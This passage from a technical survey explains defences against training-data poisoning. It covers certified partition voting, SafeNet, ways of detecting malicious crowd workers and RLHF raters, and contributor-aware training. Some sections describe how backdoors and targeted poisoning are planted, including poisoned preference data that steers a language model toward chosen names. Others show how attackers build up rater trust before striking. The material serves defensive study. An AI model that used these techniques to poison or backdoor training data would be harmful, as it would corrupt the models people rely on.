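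In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi had the ensemble distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. They first sorted the 13,007 unlabelled training images into two clusters, then gave each base model a single label, used only to establish which cluster was which digit. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer would have stayed the same even with 5,952 labels (45.8%) flipped.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the base models learn from as little data as possible. In that case, the main way to improve these certificates substantially is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

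### Letting models share samples

Bagging is an older technique that trains each model on its own random subset of the data. A sample can land in several subsets, so one poisoned sample may change several votes. The defender estimates how a model trained on a random subset would vote, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues compare published CIFAR-10 results. With 10 poisoned samples, Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of test images, while methods based on random subsets certified less than 40%. With 20 poisoned samples, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is inexact because the random-subset certificates cover a somewhat broader range of attacks.

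Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, also reuses samples but follows a fixed plan. The defender splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, giving each part to $d$ models and each model $d$ parts. Each model still sees $1/k$ of the data, and each sample still reaches $1/k$ of the models.

This helps because the defender knows which models share each part and how they currently vote. Suppose a sample reaches four models, of which two vote "dog", one votes "cat" and one votes "bird". An attacker who wants "cat" to win can cut the lead of "dog" over "cat" by two for each "dog" vote changed and by one for the "bird" vote, but gains nothing from the model that already votes "cat". The lead can therefore shrink by at most five, whereas a worst-case count that ignored the current votes would allow for eight. The certificate adds up these smaller losses, starting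 with the parts where the attacker could do the most damage.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against 10 or 20 added or removed samples.

| Method | Models trained | Accuracy without poison | Certified, 10 changes | Certified, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation, $k=50$ | 50 | 70.15% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
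| Finite Aggregation, $k=50$, $d=32$ | 1,600 | 70.44% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, $k=250$ | 250 | 55.84% | 44.31% | 34.01% |
| Finite Aggregation, $k=250$, $d=16$ | 4,000 | 55.90% | 46.52% | 37.56% |

Finite Aggregation improves the certificates by up to about four percentage points without lowering accuracy, but the defender has to train 16 or 32 times as many models. The choice of $k$ matters more. A defender who expects 20 poisoned samples should prefer 250 parts to 50, although this lowers ordinary accuracy by about 14 points.

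Run-Off Election counts the votes differently and can use the same base models. It holds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. In the earlier example, the seven models that voted for neither "dog" nor "cat" would now choose one of them. If five chose "dog", the count would be 36 to 14, and the gap would grow from 19 to 22. The certificate also has to rule out attacks that change which classes reach the second round.

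### Deciding which model gets which sample

An attacker who knows the hash function can send a poisoned image to any part by adjusting a few pixels. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already covers the worst case, where every poisoned sample lands in a different part and the attack reaches as many parts as possible.

However, the rule must place each sample without reference to the others. If the defender sorted the images and assigned them to the models in turn, one extra image near the front would move every later image to the next model, so a single poisoned sample could change every vote. Levine and Feizi assign samples this way only when the attacker can change nothing but labels, because the order of the images is then fixed. This method makes the parts more equal in size, and on MNIST with 3,000 models it raised the median certificate from 606 flipped labels to 645.

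Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose assigning each sample to a partition based on its estimated risk. If a defender could send most of the poison to a few models, the rest would vote correctly, and the ensemble might tolerate far more poison than one with random or hash-based partitions. But if the risk estimate depends on the rest of the dataset, a poisoned sample can change where clean samples go, and the proof above no longer holds. The defender would have to rely on the risk estimate, whereas a hash-based certificate holds wherever the poison lands.

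### From samples to contributors

A certificate that counts samples offers little protection against a malicious contributor, who can poison any number of their own samples. If the defender keeps each contributor's data together, all of that poison affects the same vote or votes, and the certificate can count contributors instead.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, did this for federated learning. The server draws random groups of $k$ contributors from the total of $n$ and trains a separate model with each group, using any federated method. The models then vote. A group is safe if it contains no malicious contributors. If $m$ contributors are malicious, the share of possible groups that are safe is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of models that vote for the leading class and the runner-up when everyone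 is honest. The prediction cannot change if

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The right-hand side is twice the share of groups that contain at least one malicious contributor, because each affected model can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 1,000 simulated contributors and 500 models, each trained by a group of ten. With 20 malicious contributors, about 18% of groups are affected, so the top class must lead by about 37 percentage points for the guarantee to hold. The vote classified 88% of test images correctly with at least that margin. This share, called certified accuracy, fell to zero at 61 malicious contributors, because about 47% of groups then contain an attacker and even a unanimous vote among 500 models leaves too little margin after allowing for sampling error. On data from 30 real smartphone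 users, with every possible pair as a group, certified accuracy fell to zero at nine malicious users.

With random groups, each contributor belongs to several groups, so one malicious contributor can change several votes. A later paper, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also tested a version that hashes each contributor's user ID to place it in exactly one group. A malicious contributor can then change only one vote, and Levine and Feizi's formula applies with contributors in place of samples. With 500 groups, or two contributors per group on average, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% when 100 of the 1,000 contributors were malicious. The version with random groups could certify nothing at that level.

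The server doesn't need to inspect individual updates for this vote. If each group uses plain averaging, the server can still use secure aggregation within the group and receive only the sum of the group's updates. But if a group has only two contributors, a contributor who sees the sum can subtract its own update to recover the other's. Using larger groups improves privacy but reduces the number of votes.

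User IDs stop existing contributors from changing groups, but an attacker can still register more accounts. A certificate against 100 malicious contributors is useful only if the operator has reason to believe the attacker controls no more than 100.

### One owner, one vote

In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), every contributor trains its own model and has one vote. The system is designed for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. They can use secure multiparty computation, in which each owner splits its data into random-looking shares and sends them to several servers. The servers can calculate with the shares jointly, but no single server can read the data. The usual approach is to train one model this way on all the data, but then nobody can check the data for poison.

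SafeNet moves the training out of the secure computation:

1. Each owner sets aside some of its data for validation (10% in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest.
2. The owner sends its model and validation data to the servers as secret shares.
3. Inside the secure computation, the servers test every model on the pooled validation data and exclude those whose accuracy is below a threshold.
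4. For each new input, the remaining models vote inside the secure computation, and only the person who asked learns the result.

The filter relies on most owners being honest, so that most validation labels are correct. It removes crude attacks, such as a model trained only on poisoned data, and it may also remove honest models trained on unusual data. It doesn't reliably catch backdoored models, so the vote protects against backdoors. A malicious owner can submit any model but has only one vote.

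Chaudhari and colleagues derive how many malicious owners the vote can tolerate. Suppose $t$ of the $m$ owners are malicious and their models are always wrong. The other $m-t$ models are each wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, so on average $p(m-t)$ of them are wrong at once. The wrong votes average less than half of the total when

$$t + p(m-t) < \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad t < \frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

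With 20 owners and an error rate of 20%, the bound is 7.5, so the ensemble tolerates at most seven malicious owners. But with seven, an average of 9.6 of the 20 votes are wrong, and chance will often push that number to ten. If the clean models make independent errors and all wrong votes go to the same class, the vote is right only about half the time with seven malicious owners, and about 96% of the time with three. The theorem guarantees only about a 3% chance of a correct vote with seven, because its approximation is loose near the limit.

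### When clean models make the same mistakes

The bound depends on the clean models making independent errors, but real models share many of their mistakes because a badly written digit is hard for all of them to classify.

SafeNet's own results show that the models' errors are far from independent. In the MNIST experiment with 20 owners, a single owner's model was 80.05% accurate, almost exactly the accuracy in the example above. If errors at that rate were independent, a vote among 20 clean models would be more than 99% accurate, but the actual vote reached only 89.48%. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of how many malicious owners a real ensemble could tolerate.

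The certificate for an individual prediction doesn't need this assumption. SafeNet calculates it from the gap in votes between the two leading classes, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, so the vote count already includes any shared mistakes. The certificate does take the set of accepted models as given, and malicious owners could try to get clean models excluded by poisoning the validation data. Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how much validation data makes this unlikely. With eight malicious owners out of 20, an error rate of 20% and a threshold of 30% accuracy, 60 validation samples are enough for all the clean models to pass with 99% probability.

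### SafeNet under attack

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with a single model trained jointly on all the data. They used handwritten 1s and 7s divided among 20 owners, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, divided among ten owners. The table gives the attack success rate with one malicious owner. In the low-confidence attacks, the attacker tried to change the labels of 100 chosen inputs that a separate model already classified with low confidence.

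| Task | Attack | Joint model | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Low-confidence inputs | 94% | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Low-confidence inputs | 100% | 32% |

On the two digits, the backdoor success rate stayed at 0% with up to nine malicious owners, the largest possible minority of 20. This task is very easy, with accuracy around 99%, so the clean models nearly always agree. On low-confidence inputs they disagree, and one extra vote can change the result. Some of the errors counted as backdoor successes on these inputs are mistakes that the ensemble would have made without an attack.

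On CIFAR-10, a harder task, each of ten owners adapted the last layer of a network already trained on other photographs. Their vote was 62.8% accurate, close to the 65% of a network adapted using all the data. But it classified only 51.9% of test images correctly by a margin wide enough to tolerate any one malicious owner, and only 39.8% by a margin wide enough to tolerate any two.

SafeNet also certified more predictions than Cao, Jia and Gong's method on handwriting from 100 people. To equalise the time each prediction took, Chaudhari and colleagues limited the other method to 100 models. Cao and colleagues had found that using 500 models instead of 100 significantly improved their certificates, so the comparison probably understates their method's performance. The comparison also used random groups, which are weaker than the non-overlapping groups in *FLCert*.

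On Fashion-MNIST, the servers' share of SafeNet's training was 39 times faster than training a joint model with ten passes over the data, because the owners do most of the training themselves. Each prediction took about 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers run every model.

### Certificates for text and networks

A language model produces text one token at a time, so an ensemble has to vote many times to write one answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition certificates to this setting and tests a 20-model ensemble of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, against a real attack. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer) to promote a chosen name or topic. Against a single model trained on all the data, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time when the target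 was "Trump" and 24.3% when it was "Starbucks", compared with 1.49% and 1.56% against the ensemble. Making the models' word choices more random raised the single model's rates to 47.0% and 37.1%, but the ensemble's stayed below 3%.

No 20-model vote could certify its output against this attack, because poisoning 10% of the data is enough to put poisoned examples in every part. The ensemble's resistance has therefore been shown only by experiment. One likely reason for it is that each part contained only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may be too few for the attack to work. But a model trained on a twentieth of the preference data also learns less from the honest examples, so the ensemble may have lost some of the benefits of the training, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

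Some kinds of data are hard to divide. Graph neural networks classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that when the defender simply splits the links among more than about 30 models, the vote becomes less accurate than a network that ignores the links. The paper's own method recovers much of the lost accuracy. But if the attacker can change both labels and links, the defender can divide the data into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one change.

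Another way to strengthen certificates is to calculate how many poisoned samples it takes to change a model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the base models' internals to calculate how robust an ensemble is to the worst possible set of flipped labels. If changing a base model's vote takes five flipped labels, the certificate counts all five.

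### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate doesn't identify the poison or the person who supplied it. In the vote of 31 to 12, 19 of the 50 models disagreed with the majority, and all 19 may have been clean. The defender therefore has no grounds to exclude anyone, and a malicious contributor can keep taking part and recruit others. Removing the poison requires a separate method, such as the voting on training samples that Cretu and colleagues used.

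A certificate guarantees only that the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without the poison, and that answer may be wrong. If 45 of 50 clean models mistake a wolf for a dog, the certificate guarantees that about 20 poisoned samples can't change the wrong answer. Published certified accuracy figures exclude such cases because researchers know the correct labels of their test images. In use, the defender doesn't know the correct label, and the answer can be wrong even when the vote margin is wide.

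The same limit applies to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting's protection against them assumes the trigger has no effect on clean models. If a patch on a stop sign hides enough of it to confuse models trained on clean data, they may vote confidently for the wrong sign without any poisoning.

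## How are malicious human labellers found when the right answers are unknown?

Organisations often hire people to label data through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They can see which account sent each label, but they don't know the right answers, so they give each item to several workers and compare their labels. This gives them a vote on each item and a record of how often each pair of workers agrees, which they can use to estimate each worker's accuracy.

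### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose workers label pictures as "dog" (+1) or "cat" (−1), and half the pictures show dogs. Each worker is as accurate on dogs as on cats, and makes mistakes independently of the others. For a worker with accuracy $a$, let $q = 2a - 1$. Then $q$ is 1 for a worker who is always right, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Now multiply two workers' answers to the same picture. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1 + q_i q_j)/2$, so over many pictures the average product is

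$$\overline{x_i x_j} = q_i\, q_j$$

The defender can measure the left-hand side without knowing any right answers. With three workers there are three such averages, enough to solve for the three values of $q$. Suppose the average is 0.36 for workers A and B, −0.24 for A and C, and −0.24 for B and C. Then

$$q_A^2 = \frac{0.36 \times (-0.24)}{-0.24} = 0.36$$

If $q_A$ is 0.6, then $q_B$ is 0.6 and $q_C$ is −0.4, so A and B are right 80% of the time and C is right 30% of the time. But $q_A$ could also be −0.6, which reverses the other signs too, so that A and B are right 20% of the time and C is right 70%. Both solutions fit the data perfectly. To choose between them, the defender has to assume that at least two of the three workers do better than chance. If A and B are attackers, this assumption leads the defender to trust them and distrust C.

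The estimates are also noisy. With 100 shared pictures, the measured averages could easily be off by 0.1.

Workers who cooperate cause a different error. Suppose A and B copy their answers from a shared list that is 70% right, while C works alone and is 80% right. A and B always agree, so the calculation estimates their accuracy at 100% and C's at only 62%. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents an algorithm that can estimate error rates even when almost half of the workers collude, as long as the rest make independent mistakes.

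### Estimating labels and workers together

Majority voting gives a worker who guesses the same weight as one who is nearly always right. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, trace most of the methods that try to improve on it to a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The usual way to apply the model is as follows:

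1. Estimate the label of each item, at first by majority vote.
2. Treat these estimates as correct and draw up an error table for each worker. It records how often the worker answered "dog" and how often "cat" when the picture showed a dog, and the same for pictures of cats.
3. Estimate the labels again, weighting each answer according to the worker's error table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

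The error tables help with workers who favour one answer. A worker who answers "dog" to everything is right about every dog and wrong about every cat, so that worker's "dog" carries no information and gets no weight. Banning everyone who gives only one answer would also remove accurate workers. If 90% of the pictures show dogs, a perfectly accurate worker who labels five of them has a 59% chance of answering "dog" every time.

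For a worker who is equally accurate on both classes, the weight in step 3 is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This gives a weight of 1.39 to a worker who is right 80% of the time, 0 to one who guesses, and −0.85 to one who is right 30% of the time. Suppose A answers "dog" while B and C answer "cat", and their accuracies are 80%, 80% and 30% respectively, as in the example above. A majority vote gives "cat". In the weighted vote, A and B cancel out, and C's "cat" counts as evidence for "dog" because C's weight is negative. The probability that the picture shows a dog is 70%.

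Once the defender works out that an attacker is flipping every label, the attacker's labels are as useful as a perfect worker's. A cleverer attacker therefore tries to be wrong less predictably or to appear to be right.

Because the method starts from a majority vote, it is vulnerable to attackers who outnumber honest workers on individual items. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if honest workers are always right but attackers outnumber them on every item, both majority voting and this method return the wrong label for every item. Six attackers who mislabel every picture could do this against 1,000 honest workers if only five honest workers label each picture. Limiting how many items one account may label would force the attacker to open more accounts.

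### Penalising workers who disagree

Jagabathula and colleagues propose two ways of finding such attackers, both of which use only the items on which workers disagree. In the soft-penalty method, the workers who gave the same answer to an item share one penalty point equally. If four workers answer "dog" and one answers "cat", each of the four gets a quarter of a point and the fifth gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they labelled.

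This method catches careless workers and attackers who act alone, but a group that outnumbers the honest workers on each item can evade it. In the example with six attackers, each attacker gets a sixth of a point per picture and each honest worker gets a fifth, so removing the six workers with the highest scores would remove only honest ones.

In the hard-penalty method, one worker on each side of the dispute takes the whole point, and the defender chooses these workers to spread the points as evenly as possible. A worker's score is the total of these points, not the average. If the example has 1,200 pictures, the 1,200 points for wrong labels can fall only on the six attackers, who get 200 each. The 1,200 points for right labels are spread over 1,000 honest workers, who get one or two each if they share the pictures evenly. However, honest workers who label many disputed items also collect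 many points. Jagabathula and colleagues recommend the soft penalty when attackers label few items and the hard penalty when they label many.

Attackers who can see the honest workers' answers can do some damage that no method can undo from the labels alone. In the simplest case, one honest worker labels some items and one attacker gives the opposite answer to each. Every item then has one label of each kind, so the data can't show which worker is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this to $k$ attackers and $r$ honest workers per item, and prove that in the worst case the attackers can cause at least about $k/(2r)$ items to be labelled wrongly, whatever method the defender uses. With five honest labels per item, 100 attackers can corrupt at least about ten items. Buying more labels per item lowers this number.

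In tests on five real datasets, including judgments of whether documents were relevant to a topic and whether tweets were positive, using the penalties to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of six label-combining methods by 9.8% on average. This shows that the penalties identify unhelpful workers in real data, but not how often they identify attackers, because nobody knows whether the removed workers were malicious.

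### When most of the raters are dishonest

These penalties require an honest majority, but *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a defender can sometimes do without one. In the paper's setting, a manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, and raters score the items from 0 to 1. Only a share $\alpha$ of the raters has to be reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager also rates a few items personally.

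Reliable raters put the items in roughly the same order, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large. The manager compares each group's ratings with his or her own and keeps the group that matches best. In practice, two raters will rarely have scored the same items, so the method first fills in the missing ratings. It can do this because the reliable raters' complete ratings would all follow a single pattern.

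The manager's own ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Attackers could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but shuffle which item gets which score. The data would then contain two internally consistent groups, and only outside information could show which was honest. The three-worker example had a similar ambiguity, since reversing every sign also fitted the data.

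Neither the manager nor any rater has to do more work as the collection grows, provided the number of raters grows with it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of ratings needed is

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}\ \text{ from each rater and }\ \frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ from the manager}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of items the manager wants to keep and $\epsilon$ is how far their average quality may fall below that of the true best items. If 20% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the best tenth with an error of 0.1, this comes to 1,000 ratings from the manager and 12.5 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem proves that recovery is possible without an honest majority, but it doesn't offer a practical guarantee for a labelling project.

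### Earning weight and then using it

An attacker can gain influence over any method that gives more weight to workers who agree with the others by behaving well most of the time. Miao and colleagues developed attacks of this kind on the Dawid and Skene method. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does the same for numerical ratings, such as how strongly a text expresses an emotion on a scale from −100 to 100.

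They attacked two methods, including one called CRH, which alternates between two calculations. It takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item, then gives each worker a new weight:

$$w_u = \ln\frac{\text{total squared distance of all workers' ratings from the averages}}{\text{total squared distance of worker } u\text{'s ratings from the averages}}$$

The attackers choose ratings that move the averages for their target items as far as possible, while staying within the range of the honest ratings to avoid being noticed as outliers. Where an attacker has little chance of moving an average, they give an ordinary rating instead. This brings their ratings closer to the averages, which raises their weight and therefore their influence on the other targets. When 20% of workers were malicious, the attackers ended up with higher weights than the honest workers.

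In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts, with ten ratings per text. Fang and colleagues added four attackers, so that 10% of the workers were malicious and each target text received one false rating. The average squared change in the results was 93.69, which means a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale.

Fang and colleagues then tested two defences. In the first, the server sorts an item's ratings, splits them into a few groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. In the second, the server removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. The second did better, but it requires the number of malicious workers to be known. Both became less reliable as that number grew. On temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the median defence still had an average squared error of 14.57, or a typical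 error of 3.8 degrees.

### Eight methods under attack

*Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, 2021) compared eight methods by adding simulated attackers to two sets of real answers. In the Product dataset, 176 workers judged whether 8,315 pairs of descriptions referred to the same product, with three answers per pair. In the PosSent dataset, 85 workers judged whether 1,000 tweets were good or bad for a company's reputation, with 20 answers per tweet.

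The comparison includes majority voting, the Dawid and Skene method, and both of Jagabathula and colleagues' penalties. BCC is a Bayesian relative of the Dawid and Skene method. KOS and PM give each worker a single reliability score instead of an error table. LAA-S is a neural network that learns to compress all the answers to a question into one label from which it can reconstruct them.

In the simplest attack, malicious workers answered every question wrongly. The table gives the area under each method's curve of accuracy against the share of malicious workers, from 0% to 60%. A method that was always right would score 60.

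| Method | Product (3 answers per question) | PosSent (20 answers per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| LAA-S | 40.1 | 34.1 |
| KOS | 38.5 | 33.6 |
| Majority voting | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| Hard penalty | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| BCC | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Soft penalty | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| PM | 30.9 | 34.1 |

Four of the seven more elaborate methods did worse than majority voting on Product. The scores on PosSent are too close to show a clear winner.

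The ranking changed when the attackers answered truthfully except on chosen questions, which made up 20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because they answered most questions correctly, but accuracy on the targeted questions fell, most of all for BCC and the Dawid and Skene method. The log-odds weights help explain this. An attacker who is truthful about 90% of the tweets gets a weight of 2.20, while an honest worker who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, so four attackers can outvote six honest workers on a targeted tweet. LAA-S resisted this attack best, followed by the soft penalty.

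Tahmasebian also simulated attackers who knew the method and everyone else's answers, and chose their answers to do the most damage without losing their reputation for reliability. When they attacked all questions, accuracy fell to zero with far fewer attackers than in the simple attack. An attack designed for the Dawid and Skene method worked about as well on the other methods, and attackers who saw only a fifth of the honest answers still did a lot of damage. LAA-S again came first, though only by a small margin over KOS when the attackers targeted all questions. BCC came second when they targeted a few.

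Tahmasebian concludes that LAA-S is the most robust method overall. The ranking comes from simulated attackers and two datasets of yes-or-no questions, so it may not hold for other tasks. It is easier to generalise the finding that attacks are harder when each question has more answers, because each false answer must then outweigh more honest ones.

### Test questions with known answers

An employer can also mix in questions to which it already knows the answers. Even a few of these can show which of two groups of workers is honest, but judging individual workers takes more. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the employer wants to keep workers who are right 80% of the time and exclude those who guess. With ten test questions and a pass mark of seven, 88% of the good workers pass, but so do 17% of the guessers. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, 91% of the good workers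 and 6% of the guessers pass.

An employer who tests 1,000 workers on 20 questions each with known answers pays for 20,000 responses that add no new labels. Establishing the correct answers can also be difficult and expensive, as Jagabathula and colleagues note. The employer can save money by reusing test questions, but workers who cooperate can then warn each other about them. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that known answers make little sense for open-ended tasks such as translating a paragraph, where several answers may be equally good.

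Test questions work poorly against an attacker with a narrow target. If the attacker corrupts only 1% of the items and answers the rest honestly, 20 randomly chosen test questions will include none of the targeted items 82% of the time. The attacker then passes as easily as an honest worker, and the employer may trust the attacker's answers more as a result.

### People who rate chatbot answers

Developers of language models pay people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A labeller who deliberately chooses bad answers can therefore influence how the finished model behaves.

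Comparing raters is harder here because honest people have different preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual quality checks therefore don't carry over to preference data, where comparisons have no true label. For example, a method that rewards agreement would give less weight to an honest minority who prefer blunt answers. Two honest groups with different tastes can also look much like a group of honest raters and a group of attackers.

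Attackers may need to poison only a small share of the preference data. *SAFER* (2025) cites two 2024 studies of such attacks. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a harmful backdoor in a model trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated the model and got past conventional defences.

Lowering the reward model's overall quality takes a much larger share of corrupted labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the strength of the reward signal halved. Yet the usual measure of quality, the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the preferred answer, hardly changed. A developer who relied on this measure could miss far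 more corruption than the 0.3% and 0.5% in the earlier attacks.

Asking raters to check their own records may not help either. In another of Wu's experiments, the researcher secretly swapped people's choices, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps. If an attacker altered honest raters' recorded choices, most raters would probably not notice.

There is much less evidence on how well developers can catch malicious raters. *SAFER* notes that most research has demonstrated attacks without systematically exploring how to detect or correct them. Its method examines features inside the reward model to find individual comparisons that are problematic or unusually influential. This could help developers clean the data, but a bad comparison doesn't prove that the rater was malicious.

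Filtering raters by consistency can also change the combined ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Nothing suggests that these raters were malicious. A developer who removes suspected attackers could change the values the model learns just as much, even if all the removed raters were honest.

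*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using questions with known answers to encourage preference raters to work carefully. Nearly everyone must agree on the answers, as with a choice between a helpful response and an irrelevant one. These questions can expose someone who clicks at random, but a rater who wants to bias the model on a single political topic can answer all of them correctly.

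## How can devices check one another's data by labelling it?

Paying several people to label every item is expensive, but devices that have already trained models can provide extra labels cheaply. In peer labelling, other contributors' models label a contributor's samples, and the defender compares their answers with the labels the contributor supplied:

1. Each device trains a model on its own data.
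2. It sends some of its samples to several other devices, without the labels, and sends the labels to the server.
3. The models on the other devices label the samples.
4. The server compares the answers with the supplied labels and flags every sample on which enough peers disagree with the label.

The server can also score each contributor by the share of its samples that it flags.

### Four peers and one label

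Suppose every picture shows a dog or a cat, and four peers label each one. Each peer is right 90% of the time, the peers make mistakes independently, and the server flags a label when at least three of them disagree with it. A peer disagrees with a flipped label when the peer is right, and with a correct label when the peer is wrong. The chances of a flag are therefore

$$\text{flipped label: } 0.9^4 + 4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.948$$

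$$\text{correct label: } 0.1^4 + 4 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.004$$

If 100 labels out of 10,000 are flipped, the server flags about 95 of them along with 37 correct ones, a precision of 72%.

An honest contributor with 100 samples gets 0.4 flags on average, while a dishonest one who flips 20 labels gets about 19. But a contributor who flips a single label gets only 1.3 on average, and about 31% of honest contributors get at least one flag. The score is therefore useful for finding contributors who flip many labels, but it can't reliably identify an attacker who needs only a few poisoned samples.

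The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Attackers acting as peers agree with every flipped label and dispute every correct one.

| Peers | Flipped labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest, 90% accurate, independent | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| Four honest, 70% accurate, independent | 65.2% | 8.4% |
| Three honest, one attacker | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Two honest, two attackers | 0% | 19% |
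| Four honest, half of each peer's mistakes shared by all | 93.5% | 5.1% |
| Four honest, all mistakes shared | 90% | 10% |

Peers are likely to be inaccurate when each device has little data. Yu and Fang, in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, study devices that hold too few samples to recognise poison alone but enough between them to learn the task. In their setting, the affected devices are honest and don't know that someone has corrupted their data. They propose a way for the devices to detect the poison together. With $m$ devices that hold $n$ samples each, and a model of complexity $d$, the harm that remains is at most of the order of

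$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding devices shrinks the second term but not the first. Yu and Fang also prove a lower limit on the harm, which their method matches as the number of devices grows without bound. More devices therefore can't fully make up for having too few samples on each.

### When peers make the same mistakes

In the last two rows of the table, each peer is still right 90% of the time, but the peers now fail on some of the same pictures. This could happen if every device had photographs of dogs outdoors and none of dogs on sofas. The server still catches almost as many flipped labels as before, but it also flags far more correct ones. If the peers share all their mistakes and 1% of labels are flipped, precision falls from 72% to about 8%.

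Real models share many mistakes, as SafeNet's results on handwritten digits showed, and this mostly hurts contributors with unusual data. If the peers all mistake wolves for dogs, the server flags the one contributor who has photographs of wolves and labels them correctly. Deleting those photographs would remove the examples the other models most need. An attacker who knows about this shared mistake can label wolves as dogs without the server ever flagging them.

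### Using everyone's pictures but only one contributor's labels

An organisation that holds all the data can train better peers by giving each model everyone's inputs but only one contributor's labels. Dawson, Umer and Polikar call this contributor-aware training in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022). The organisation only has to record which contributor sent each sample, and an anonymous tag is enough.

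Dawson and colleagues train one model per contributor, using that contributor's labelled samples and everyone else's samples as unlabelled data. Learning from both labelled and unlabelled data is called semi-supervised learning. For photographs, they use FixMatch. When the model is confident about an unlabelled picture, FixMatch treats the model's answer as the label and trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.

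Suppose an attacker adds a small patch to its pictures and labels them all "aeroplane". Only the model trained on the attacker's labels gets the patch and the false label together. The other models get the patched pictures without labels, so they don't learn to connect the patch with aeroplanes. When the attacker later gives the system a patched picture of a dog, one model may classify it as "aeroplane", but the others should outvote it.

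Dawson and colleagues divided each dataset among five contributors, of whom one to three were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data, put its trigger on every picture and changed every label to its target class. The honest contributors supplied the rest in equal parts. The table shows accuracy with one attacker, on ordinary test pictures and on the same pictures with the trigger added.

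| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, triggered | Contributor-aware, clean | Contributor-aware, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

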